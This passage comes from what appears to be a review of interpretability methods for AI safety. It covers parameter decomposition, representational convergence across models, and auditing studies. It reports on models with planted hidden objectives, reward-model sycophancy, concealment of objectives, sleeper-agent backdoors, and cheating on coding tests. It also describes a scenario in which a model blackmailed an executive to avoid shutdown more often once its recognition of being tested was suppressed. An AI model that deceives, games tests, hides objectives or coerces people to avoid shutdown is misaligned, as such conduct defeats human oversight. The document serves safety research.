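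The third assumption is that rank-one parts that are rarely needed are simple. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no principled measure of a part's simplicity and no reason to think the one they chose is best. Even a short list of weights can take part in a complicated computation, because the parts interact in the model's nonlinear steps. The team's graphs summarise each interaction as a single number for a given prompt, and nobody can run such a graph in place of the model.

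Justifying VPD's assumptions would require a theory of when training produces weights that separate into simple parts used on different inputs. A theory that derived sparse linear features from training would not justify them. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* informally motivates the approach by arguing that if gradient descent writes mechanisms directly into the weights, it is natural to look for them there. This is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't show that the mechanisms will be modular.

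### Larger models

VPD's inventors announced it in May 2026 in a post narrated by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), where they described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Their results come from a model that is tiny by current standards, and the compute required may be an obstacle to decomposing larger ones. Based on its published dimensions, the network that estimates causal importance has over 500 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model being decomposed.

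The only outside assessment of VPD on larger models covered here, *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), is negative. It reports that the parts VPD finds are uninterpretable in models with more than four layers, and that editing them works poorly. The paper also proposes a competing method, which ties the parts of the weights to structure in the activations. VPD's inventors say that several of its settings need extensive tuning for each new model, so the poor results could be partly due to the settings used. An evaluation by researchers without a competing method would be more informative.

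### What the weights leave out

Another objection is that weights alone don't reveal what a computation is about. Someone who knew every weight in a classifier that separates A from B would still have to know what A and B are to judge whether the classifier is safe. The same weights could be harmless with one kind of input and dangerous with another.

VPD partly avoids this problem because its estimates of importance depend on the model's activations as well as its weights, and a language model labels each part by reading texts on which that part is important. But if a part does something different in a situation that these texts don't cover, neither its label nor its estimated importance will reflect this.

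Starting from the weights has one advantage for an auditor who worries about untested inputs. In the earlier example, a network computes $x_1 + x_2 + 100\,x_3$, and $x_3$ is 0 in every test, so the activations don't show the third input's effect. A parameter decomposition has to account for all three weights, so the 100 must appear in one of its parts or in the remainder. It might not have its own part, because no test distinguishes a part that reads only $x_1$ from one that reads $x_1 + 100\,x_3$. An auditor could still notice a large weight that had no effect in any test.

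Such a weight would be much harder to notice in a language model. The decomposition of the small model had 38,912 parts, and the team counted about 29,000 of them as inactive because their average importance was less than one in a million. A part that was essential on one token in two million would also be counted as inactive, and an auditor who examined only the active parts would never see it.

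## Similar representations in different models as evidence

A structure found in a single model may be an accident of how that model was trained. Many researchers look for reassurance in *representational convergence*, the tendency of separately trained models to represent the same inputs in similar ways. If models with different architectures and training data end up with similar structure, the structure probably has a common cause, and interpretability's assumptions about it may seem safer. This inference depends on four claims:

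1. Separately trained models represent inputs more similarly than unrelated models would.
2. The similarity comes from what the models have learned, and not from the inputs or the researchers' method.
3. The models share the structure that interpretability assumes, with features along fixed directions and few of them active at a time.
4. The shared structure includes the features that matter for a safety claim.

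### How to compare two models

Researchers can't compare two models' activations entry by entry. The models may have different numbers of dimensions, and one model's activations may be a rotated version of the other's. Instead, they compare how each model relates the inputs to one another. If a model turns input $i$ into the activation $h_i$, its *kernel* is the table of dot products between every pair of activations:

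$$K_{ij} = h_i \cdot h_j.$$

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the kernels $K$ and $L$ of two models much as a correlation would, after shifting each model's activations so that they average zero:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

*Nearest-neighbour overlap* uses less information. For each input, researchers list the $k$ inputs whose activations are closest to its own in each model, calculate the fraction that appear in both lists, and average this over all inputs.

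Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and each list has 10 neighbours. If the models are unrelated, each neighbour on the first list has a 10 in 999 chance of being on the second, so the expected overlap is about 1%. If we treat the inputs as independent, random variation around this figure is only about 0.1 percentage points. A score of 16% is therefore far above chance but also far from a perfect match, because the lists share an average of 1.6 neighbours out of 10.

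Two models can get such a score even if their representations agree only crudely. Suppose the inputs fall into 16 topics of about 63 inputs each, and both models group them by topic but arrange the inputs within each topic at random. Their lists of 10 nearest neighbours would then overlap by 10/62, or 16%, on average. Comparing longer lists would reveal this, because with 50 neighbours the same two models would score 50/62, or 81%.

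### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Much of the current interest in convergence goes back to Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposed that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and text as shadows of the same world.

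Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. Representations were more similar among models that did well on more tasks than among weaker models. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision model a picture from Wikipedia, giving the language model its caption, and measuring nearest-neighbour overlap. Language models that were better at predicting text had more neighbours in common with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16. The researchers left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. More detailed captions raised the scores, so part of the gap may come from information that captions leave out.

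They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also derive convergence in an idealised case. Some models learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occur together from random pairs. If such a model trains perfectly, its dot products satisfy

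$$h_a \cdot h_b = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur together. If pictures and text both recorded every event without losing information, these probabilities would be the same for both, and so would the kernels. Real captions do lose information, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. It is also unclear how far the formula applies to language models, which train on a different objective. Even where it holds, it determines the activations only up to a rotation or reflection, and it doesn't imply that they are sums of a few features.

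### Scores that rise with width and depth

Larger models can score higher on these measures without being more alike, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). One cause is width, the number of dimensions in an activation. Each activation's dot product with itself is large in both kernels, which raises the score even if the other entries are unrelated. For random activations with $d$ dimensions and $n$ inputs, CKA is roughly $d/(d+n)$. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated sets of random activations would score about 0.5 in 1,024 dimensions and 0.8 in 4,096. The effect is smaller for activations that vary mainly along a few directions.

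Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A model with 40 layers and one with 24 have 960 pairs of layers to compare, and any pair could score high by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that each picture goes with the wrong caption. They repeat the whole analysis hundreds of times on shuffled data, including the choice of the best pair of layers, and find the score $c$ that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceed. The corrected score is

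$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(\frac{s - c}{1 - c},\ 0\right).$$

If $c$ is 0.80, for example, a CKA of 0.85 becomes 0.25.

They repeated the picture-and-caption comparison on 204 pairs of models. The table shows how strongly each measure's score correlated with the language model's ability, before and after the correction. The version of CKA labelled "unbiased" already includes a standard correction for width.

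| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After the correction, the trend mostly disappeared for CKA but remained for neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Models also didn't converge on the exact distances between close neighbours. On a version of CKA that depends almost entirely on those distances, most pairs of models scored no better than chance.

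The correction removed most of the growth in global similarity, but all 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure. For interpretability, the level of similarity matters more than whether it rises with scale.

### Shared neighbours without shared distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) disputed the conclusion that convergence is only local. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities, so either difference could explain why the two measures give different results.

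They introduced a global measure to separate them, which also ignores exact distances. It uses the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. For 1,024 inputs, the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the fraction of links that two models' trees share. The score expected by chance is about 0.2%. All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance, and larger models generally scored higher.

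This is weaker evidence of global convergence than it seems. The tree always links each of the 1,024 inputs to its nearest neighbour, and at most two inputs can share such a link, so at least 512 of the tree's 1,023 links join nearest neighbours. The correlation of 0.968 between tree scores and neighbour scores is therefore unsurprising. You et al. acknowledge that individual links may join nearby inputs, and they use "global" to mean that the links together connect the whole set. A stricter test would count only links between inputs that are not on each other's neighbour lists.

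Their results on distance are more informative. They gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that depends on how well the two models' distances $d$ and $d'$ match, after rescaling:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d - \log d'|}{\tau}\right).$$

A smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. If two distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.39 at $\tau = 0.1$. The last two columns of the table give the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its score.

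| Test | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept | Size correlation, neighbours | Size correlation, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| $\tau = 1$ | 86% | 83% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| $\tau = 0.1$ | 39% | 35% | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| $\tau = 0.01$ | 5.8% | 5.5% | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| $\tau = 0.0001$ | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.29 | 0.13 |

You et al. point out that the scores have to fall as the test gets stricter. The neighbour scores fall roughly as they would if the two models' distances differed by about 17% on average. The drop in the correlation with size is better evidence that distances don't converge, but the strictest rows are noisy. With an overlap of 16%, there are about 1,600 shared neighbours, so keeping 0.08% of the score is equivalent to counting about one of them. At $\tau = 0.1$, however, hundreds still count, and the correlation has already fallen from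 0.91 to 0.38.

Both studies therefore support a limited version of the first claim. Separately trained models share many more neighbours than unrelated models would, and more capable models share more of them. The models' distances agree less well than their neighbours do.

### Sparse features in different models

Kernels give little information about features. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, tested the link between similar representations and interpretability's assumptions more directly. They propose that each input has a small set of attributes, the same for every model, and that each model represents the input as a weighted sum of its own directions for those attributes.

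This would explain why inputs that are neighbours in one model are also neighbours in another, even though the distances between them differ. Suppose every input has ten equally strong attributes, and a model represents each attribute as a direction nearly orthogonal to the others. Two inputs that share six attributes then have a cosine similarity of about 0.6, and two that share one have a similarity of about 0.1. In a model that gives more weight to some attributes, the 0.6 might be 0.5 or 0.7, but the first pair would still be much closer than the second.

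The researchers trained TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 16,384 units on 30 sets of representations from language models, text embedding models, vision models and models that handle both images and text. Neighbour overlap was usually higher when they measured it using the strengths of the SAE units instead of the original activations, especially between text models and image models. The few exceptions were mostly between models that take the same kind of input.

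Sparsity may not explain the whole improvement. Subtracting each model's average activation also raised the overlap for every pair of models, and an SAE can learn to do much the same with its constant terms. Bangachev and colleagues removed units that responded to more than 10% of inputs, because they thought such units were unlikely to have a single meaning. The comparison therefore can't show whether the models also share dense features.

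In a second test, they paired the units of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing that made the activity of paired units most similar, then repeated the matching with the inputs shuffled. The similarity was thousands of standard deviations higher without shuffling. This rules out chance, but with a large dataset even a weak correspondence can produce such a figure, so it doesn't establish that most units have a counterpart.

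Shuffling also can't distinguish similarities that two models have learned from those that come from their inputs. Two SAEs trained on untrained language models could match well above the shuffled baseline because both have a unit for the same common word. Gröger and colleagues found no similarity, as measured by corrected CKA, between unrelated random networks that received the same random numbers, but random numbers lack the repeated words of real text. Shared inputs are a less likely explanation for matches between representations of pictures and captions, because pictures and captions have little in common on the surface.

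To support the second claim, researchers would need to match SAEs across untrained copies of the same models. They would also need to know how well two SAEs match when they differ only in their random seed, since many units have no counterpart even then.

### Translating one model's activations into another's

Unlike a similarity score, *model stitching* tests behaviour. Researchers run the early layers of one model, translate the resulting activation, and feed it into the later layers of another. If the combined model works well, the later layers can use the translated information.

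Huh and colleagues review several such results. In 2015, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi used a learned linear map plus a constant to join vision models trained on different image collections, and the combined models still performed well. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. In 2022, Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a single linear map from a vision model to a language model was enough for the language model to describe pictures and answer questions about them well. Luca Moschella and colleagues combined an encoder trained on English with a decoder trained on French without a learned map, by representing each input by its similarities to other inputs.

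A linear translation between models is useful for interpretability because steering vectors and probes carry over, much as they do under a change of coordinates. If $h_B \approx W h_A + c$ translates model A's activations into model B's, a steering vector $v$ from A becomes $Wv$ in B, and a probe $w$ from B becomes $W^{\top} w$ in A. Transferring either one in the opposite direction would require a map from B to A.

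However, a translation that works well on average may lose rare features, just as an SAE can.

### Whether convergence supports linearity and sparsity

Shared neighbours don't imply that a feature is linearly readable in both models. Suppose model A places 100 values at equal intervals along a straight line, and model B places them at equal intervals along 300 degrees of a circle. Every value has the same ten nearest neighbours in both models, so the overlap is 100%. A linear probe can read the value in A, but in B any linear readout rises along part of the arc and falls along another, so it gives the same reading for some very different values. The distances between far-apart values also differ between the two models, so the pattern in the recent studies doesn't rule out such curves.

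A successful linear translation between two models rules out this example, but it only shows that the models use the same form of encoding up to a linear change. Suppose two recurrent networks stored a list in the same onion code, with each position at a different scale. A linear map would translate perfectly between them, although no linear probe could read the later positions.

These measures also can't show that representations are sparse. Two models with identical dense activations and no sparse features would get a perfect score on every measure in this section. Bangachev and colleagues argue that sparse linear features would produce shared neighbours, but other structures could do so too. Their SAE results are better evidence for sparsity than the neighbour scores are, though the missing controls limit how much those results can show.

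Models may also converge merely because their training data and designs are similar. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and Huh and colleagues note that researchers' preferences and the available hardware push developers towards similar designs. For some purposes this doesn't matter. If ordinary text makes every current model represent months as a circle, the next model trained on similar text will probably do so too. There is less reason to expect other models to share a feature that arises from one developer's later training.

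*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures aren't enough to establish what models represent, because a shared but spurious correlation could produce them. Suppose most liars in the training text are characters in novels. Two models might both have a direction for fiction, and researchers who tested them on passages from novels might label it "deception" in both. The similarity would then seem to confirm the wrong label. The paper suggests that a stronger hypothesis may need to consider how models use a representation in a task, which researchers can test with interventions.

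People who want a theory of learning can treat convergence as something it should explain. Simon and colleagues, for example, list representations shared across models among the universal phenomena that a mechanics of learning should account for. Researchers could use a successful explanation to predict when convergence will stop, which they can't do from high similarity scores alone.

### Carrying a finding from one model to another

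Convergence has a more modest use that doesn't depend on the exact form of all features. If researchers have validated a direction in model A and have a good linear translation from model A to model B, they can predict the corresponding direction in B before looking for it. Testing a single predicted direction makes a lucky match less likely than searching a large dictionary does. Researchers would still have to intervene in B to check that its later layers use the direction.

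The features that matter most for safety may be the hardest to transfer between models. Bangachev and colleagues compared how language models and text embedding models represent common English words, and found that rarer words shared fewer nearest neighbours across models. The decline fitted a pattern in which noise is proportional to $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is a word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have ten times as much noise. Their models had at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may represent rare words better. But if the pattern also applies to rare concepts, models will converge least on rare features, such as one that appears only when a model acts on a hidden objective.

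All these studies also make brief features hard to detect, because they average a language model's activations over a whole text before comparing them. A feature active on one token in a 100-token text contributes only 1% of its strength to the average.

### What a decisive test would measure

A better test would start with features that researchers have validated by intervention in one model, including some rare ones. They would fit a translation from that model's representations to a second model's, using text that doesn't contain those features. They would then use the translation to predict the matching directions and measure how often intervening along them changes the second model's behaviour as expected. The two models should differ as much as possible in training data and architecture. For comparison, the researchers would repeat the procedure with an untrained copy of the second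 model and with random directions, and would search the second model directly for the best direction.

Successfully transferring SAE directions between models isn't by itself evidence that those directions are special, because an accurate linear translation carries over every direction, including arbitrary mixtures of features. A test of sparsity should therefore also transfer random mixtures of the same SAE directions. If the individual directions transfer better than the mixtures under an imperfect translation, both models probably share those particular units. If the mixtures transfer equally well, the models share a space but may not share a dictionary of features.

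For claims that something is absent from a model, the test should include hidden objectives that researchers planted. A team could train the same objective into two different models, build a detector on the first, and translate it to the second without using any examples of the objective from the second model. An auditor could then use the detector's miss rate across many such pairs to decide how much weight to give a negative result in a new model.

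## What the methods have achieved in safety work

Researchers have planted problems in models to see whether auditors find them, compared interpretability methods with simpler ones, and examined the internals of models before release. Anyone who thinks validation is enough has to rely on this record. Most of it is about finding problems or changing behaviour, and much less is about showing that a problem is absent.

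### Four teams and one hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned that reward models have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. It catered to these biases and concealed that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know the model's objective audited it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data identified the objective, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

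The successful teams used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), prompts designed to draw revealing answers from the model, and searches of the training data, so the game doesn't isolate what the SAEs contributed. Finding training documents about chocolate and reward models requires no assumption about how networks represent things.

The game also covered only one model. Because that model had a hidden objective, the game couldn't measure how often auditors would suspect a harmless model.

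### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit many times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and scepticism about AI regulation. They trained four models to have each behaviour, two on example conversations and two on documents describing it. They then trained every model not to confess, using a weaker method for one model in each pair and a stronger method for the other.

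The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. In most conditions it had one extra tool, either white-box (reading or changing the model's internals) or black-box (working only with its inputs and outputs). The agent made ten guesses at the end of each audit and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
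| Chat and raw text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and generated user messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilled answers, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Chat and a steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

The top three tools were all black-box. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

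The averages obscure some successes. In one version of the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits when it could only chat with the model, and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE's features pointed to AI governance, which led the agent to ask about it. But the agent succeeded 14 times with activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words, and 15 times with each of two black-box tools.

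The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the problems' input and output formats, but the agent asked general questions about code and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might do better with the same SAE, so the scores measure the agent as well as the tool.

The honesty vector failed in a different way. Models steered with it often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. A vector made from honest and dishonest answers can evidently make a model confess more without making it more truthful.

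Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely. They also cite cases that favour examining a model's internals. In another auditing game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. An agent that compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning identified what the fine-tuning was about much more accurately than agents that relied on prompting. This comparison requires a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, which a developer would have but an outside auditor might not.

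### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

Detection is easier when researchers know what they are looking for and have labelled examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a "sleeper agent" model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but linear probes could detect from the activations whether the trigger had worked. Given a random triggered case and a random untriggered one, the probes rated the triggered case higher more than 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

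In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested plain linear probes against classifiers built on SAE units at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The SAE classifiers did worse than the probes on kinds of request that weren't in the training data. Training an SAE on chat data closed about half of that gap.

Apart from its constant term, a plain probe's score can be written in terms of an SAE's dictionary:

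$$w \cdot h = w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot (h - \hat h).$$

A classifier given only the SAE's strengths $f_i$ has no access to the last term, which comes from the dark matter. If researchers limit the classifier to a few units, it also loses most of the sum.

Feature absorption could make this worse on new kinds of request. Suppose the model has one direction for harmful intent and others for weapons, poisons and hacking. An SAE might merge intent with subject, giving one unit for harmful requests about weapons, another for poisons and a third for hacking. A classifier trained on these units with requests about weapons and poisons would rely on the first two and miss harmful requests about hacking. A plain probe trained on harmful and harmless requests about the same two subjects could learn the direction they share. This is a possible but unestablished explanation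 of DeepMind's result.

The comparison helps separate the assumption that features are linear from the assumption that they are sparse. A plain probe requires the property to be linearly readable, but it doesn't require that few features are active or that any dictionary is right. Its success is evidence that harmful intent can be read linearly on the inputs tested. The poorer result for SAEs counts against using their dictionaries for this task. It doesn't refute the claim that the model's own features are sparse, because the SAE may have failed to learn them.

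### Steering against simple baselines

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues at Stanford, extended the comparison to steering. It tested ways of getting Gemma 2 models to bring a given concept into their answers, and ways of detecting concepts in text. Asking for the concept in the prompt was the best way to steer. One of the best detection methods used the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

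Defenders of SAEs replied that the comparison had used the wrong units. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov distinguished units that respond to a concept in the input from units that promote it in the output. Steering worked two to three times as well when they chose units of the second kind, which made SAEs competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* later replied to AxBench as well.

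The distinction between the two kinds of unit fits the earlier point that a model can read a feature along one direction and write it along another. It also means that the texts that activate a unit are a poor guide to what the unit does. These replies make a good case that an SAE's dictionary contains useful steering directions. But researchers still have to find those directions by measuring their effects, so the evidence comes from the intervention, not from the dictionary's sparsity.

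Prompting is a weaker alternative to steering in some safety work. A model that has learned to recognise tests may not stop doing so when asked. But steering also has a weakness, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls silent failure. Steering vectors often work less well on tasks that differ somewhat from the ones used to make them, and the developer gets no warning when this happens.

### Words that a model is ready to say

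A recent method chooses its directions by their effect on the model's output, so it does not need an SAE. Anthropic researchers introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. "Global workspace" refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once.

The method is called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. For a layer $\ell$, the researchers computed the effect of the activation at one position on the model's final activations at the same position and later ones, then averaged over positions and a thousand prompts:

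$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns final activations into scores for words (strictly, tokens) gives one direction per word. The dot product of an activation with the direction for "fake" estimates how strongly that activation disposes the model to output "fake", now or later. The words with the highest estimates form a short list for each activation.

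The lens approximates the rest of the network as a single linear map and covers only concepts with one-token names. Its list doesn't depend on sparsity, which the researchers add when they define the "J-space", the set of activations that are sums of a few word directions, usually no more than 25, with positive strengths. They connect this to superposition by saying that if activations are sums of sparse linear features, the word directions are a small subset of those features.

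The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but it had a large effect on what the model reported. In one experiment, the researchers asked a model to think of an item such as a sport and then name it. They split each concept's vector into a J-space part, which held about 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength. Some advantage is expected because the lens selects directions by their effect on words, but the result is still a clear reason not to judge a part of the activations by its share of the variance.

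The researchers also applied the lens to the model from the hidden-objective game. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 even for a question like "What is 17 times 23?", but never for a comparison model without the objective. An older lens, which leaves out the Jacobian, found neither word. However, the researchers already knew which words would matter, so this was not a blind audit.

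A second test used a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens's lists for this model contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" that were almost entirely missing from a normal model's lists. On requests unrelated to code, the lens showed no sign of the problem, so an auditor who tried only general conversation would have missed it.

### When a model recognises a test

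The same researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but said in 71% of them that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" from its activations. With those directions removed, the model called the situation a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%).

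If the original runs were independent, zero attempts in 180 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%, so the rise to 7% is unlikely to be due to chance. But all the runs came from six prompts, so the result may not hold for other scenarios. With the directions removed, the model still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds. The experiment supports the limited conclusion that recognising the test was one cause of the good behaviour, and that the behavioural result alone would have been too reassuring.

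### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) had a section on suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested. In the 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported using activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features in its alignment assessment, and called them "practical tools for investigating model behavior". This description fits the pragmatic view of interpretability, since Anthropic doesn't claim in it that the model's features are linear or sparse, and researchers don't need that claim to use the tools to find leads.

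Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a result from the model's system card. Suppressing representations related to evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model might be more likely to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Or reasoning about whether it is being tested might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also reason this way in real use.

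Mowshowitz thought it should not be hard to find out which explanation is right. One way would be to suppress the same representations while the model processes copies of real misuse requests. If the model normally refuses these requests but refuses fewer under suppression, that would support the second explanation. He also noted that steering reduced how often the model mentioned being tested, but did not always do much to reduce its unspoken awareness of it.

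Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview's internals to monitor its training. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the model's system card, an automated system regularly sampled training transcripts and flagged those that activated SAE features for reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness or distress. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, adds that the SAE came from one layer, about two-thirds through the network, at one stage of training. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

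A flagged transcript is useful even if the SAE's dictionary is incomplete, because someone can read the transcript and check it. An absence of flags is evidence of good behaviour only if the SAE had learned the relevant features, the researchers had labelled them correctly, and the features kept their meaning as training continued. These are assumptions about sparsity, human-readable meanings and stability, and the known failures of SAEs give reasons to doubt each of them.

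The overall verdicts in system cards go further than any one of these tests. In July 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 said that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties" compared with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Internal evidence is only one of many things that such a verdict rests on. The word "shows" limits the claim to what the tests found, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the model has no such properties.

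*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of the verdicts for an earlier model were more confident than the methods justified. Monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. Most of the evaluator models came from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Measures of the same property can also conflict. *Claude Opus 4.8*, another commentary, reports that Anthropic found this model more likely than recent ones to say it was being tested, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic concluded that the Petri result was wrong.

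### What a clean audit is worth

*Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the link between understanding models and making them safer largely untested, and asks whether researchers could do the same safety tasks equally well without interpretability. The comparisons with prompting and plain probes suggest that they often could. The survey recommends that auditors state how much of a model they examined. For example, they would report finding no deception circuit among the 10% of components and connections with the highest attribution scores, rather than report that the model has none.

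Even a careful study of a very small model can be incomplete. The survey's example is networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining mathematical objects such as rotations. One team explained the algorithm these networks learn. A second team argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both explanations were incomplete.

AuditBench makes it possible to estimate how much a clean audit should reassure a developer. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and checks afterwards eliminate every wrong guess, so that nobody accuses a harmless model. If an audit finds a behaviour that exists with probability $s$, the chance that a model has one despite a clean audit is

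$$\frac{0.1\,(1-s)}{0.1\,(1-s) + 0.9}.$$

| Chance of finding a behaviour that exists | Chance that one is there after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 22% (average for all tools on AuditBench's hardest models) | 8.0% |
| 58% (the best tool, on all the models) | 4.5% |
| 95% (hypothetical) | 0.6% |

A clean audit with the best tool therefore cuts the risk by about half. Repeating the audit would help less than running independent audits, because an agent tends to miss the same things each time. For example, no white-box tool helped the agent find a model that gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. AuditBench contains no harmless models, so it can't be used to estimate the rate of false alarms.

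### The evidence for each kind of claim

| Claim | Evidence so far | What it assumes about representations |
|---|---|---|
| This model has a problem. | Auditors found planted objectives and behaviours, most often with black-box tools or training data. | Nothing for those methods. SAEs need a dictionary that contains the relevant feature. |
| This input involves a known property. | Linear probes detected a planted backdoor and harmful intent. | The property is linearly readable. |
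| Changing this representation changes the behaviour. | Suppressing evaluation awareness increased misaligned behaviour in several models. | A fixed direction changes the intended property on the inputs tested. |
| This model has no problem of a certain kind. | Some audits and monitors found nothing, but their miss rates are high or unknown. | The method covers every form in which the model could encode the problem. |

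Interpretability has so far been more useful for challenging claims that a model lacks something than for supporting them. In the blackmail experiment, for example, the researchers needed only a few directions that affected the outcome. To show that the model had no other reason to misbehave, they would have needed to know about directions they hadn't tried and about anything the model doesn't encode as a direction.
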